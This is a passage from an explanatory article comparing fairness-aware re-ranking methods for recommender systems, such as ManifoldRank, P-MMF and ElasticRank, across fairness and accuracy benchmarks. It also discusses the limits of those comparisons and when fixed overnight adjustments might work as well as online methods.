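Xu and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to differences in the base scores. In a regression, the entropy and skewness of the scores had the strongest relationship with fairness. This fits the way the template works, because the effect of any bonus or penalty depends on the gaps between scores. A formula that suits one recommender may be too weak or too strong for another.

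ManifoldRank was the fairest method in 41 of 42 comparisons, across the seven datasets, two list lengths and three fairness measures. P-MMF won the other one. This is a strong result, but its developers ran the test, and several choices may have helped ManifoldRank:

- It has four parameters to tune, so it had more ways to fit each dataset.
- The table doesn't give each method's exact NDCG, so some may have given up more accuracy than others.
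- The fairness measures use the summed scores that ManifoldRank tracks, while P-MMF, as originally published, counts places in lists.

Some of the wins were also tiny. On Steam with lists of ten, ManifoldRank's Gini index was 0.6608 and CPFair's was 0.6612.

A second table in the paper repeats the comparison on Amazon's industrial products, apparently with the same base recommender, list length and accuracy target. FairSync is slightly fairer than ElasticRank in the first table but slightly less fair in the second, which gives an idea of how much the results can vary.

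The test also can't show whether users were better off, because NDCG came from the base scores, which may misjudge some users' tastes.

### What the extra complexity changes

The online methods in the template all sort items by a base score and an adjustment. Rescoring can produce any kind of list that the more complex ones can. Their advantage is that they set the size of the adjustment and change it as exposure accumulates.

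That advantage can be small. In Xu and colleagues' test on the business-review dataset Yelp with lists of 20, P-MMF and the min-regularizer had the same NDCG (0.9876) and almost the same EF (−0.3350 and −0.3357). A well-set adjustment can also require little computation. In their speed test on Steam, ElasticRank was about a hundred times faster than P-MMF, and it was also fairer, with a slightly higher NDCG.

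Neither study tests a fixed adjustment for each group, calculated overnight from the previous day's lists. The web portal studied by Shah and colleagues used multipliers calculated in advance in this way. If traffic changes little from day to day, a fixed adjustment should be close to the best one for the new day's lists, and it would need no running totals. But it would react too late if a new seller joined in the morning or demand shifted during the day. An online method could begin to correct exposure within hours.
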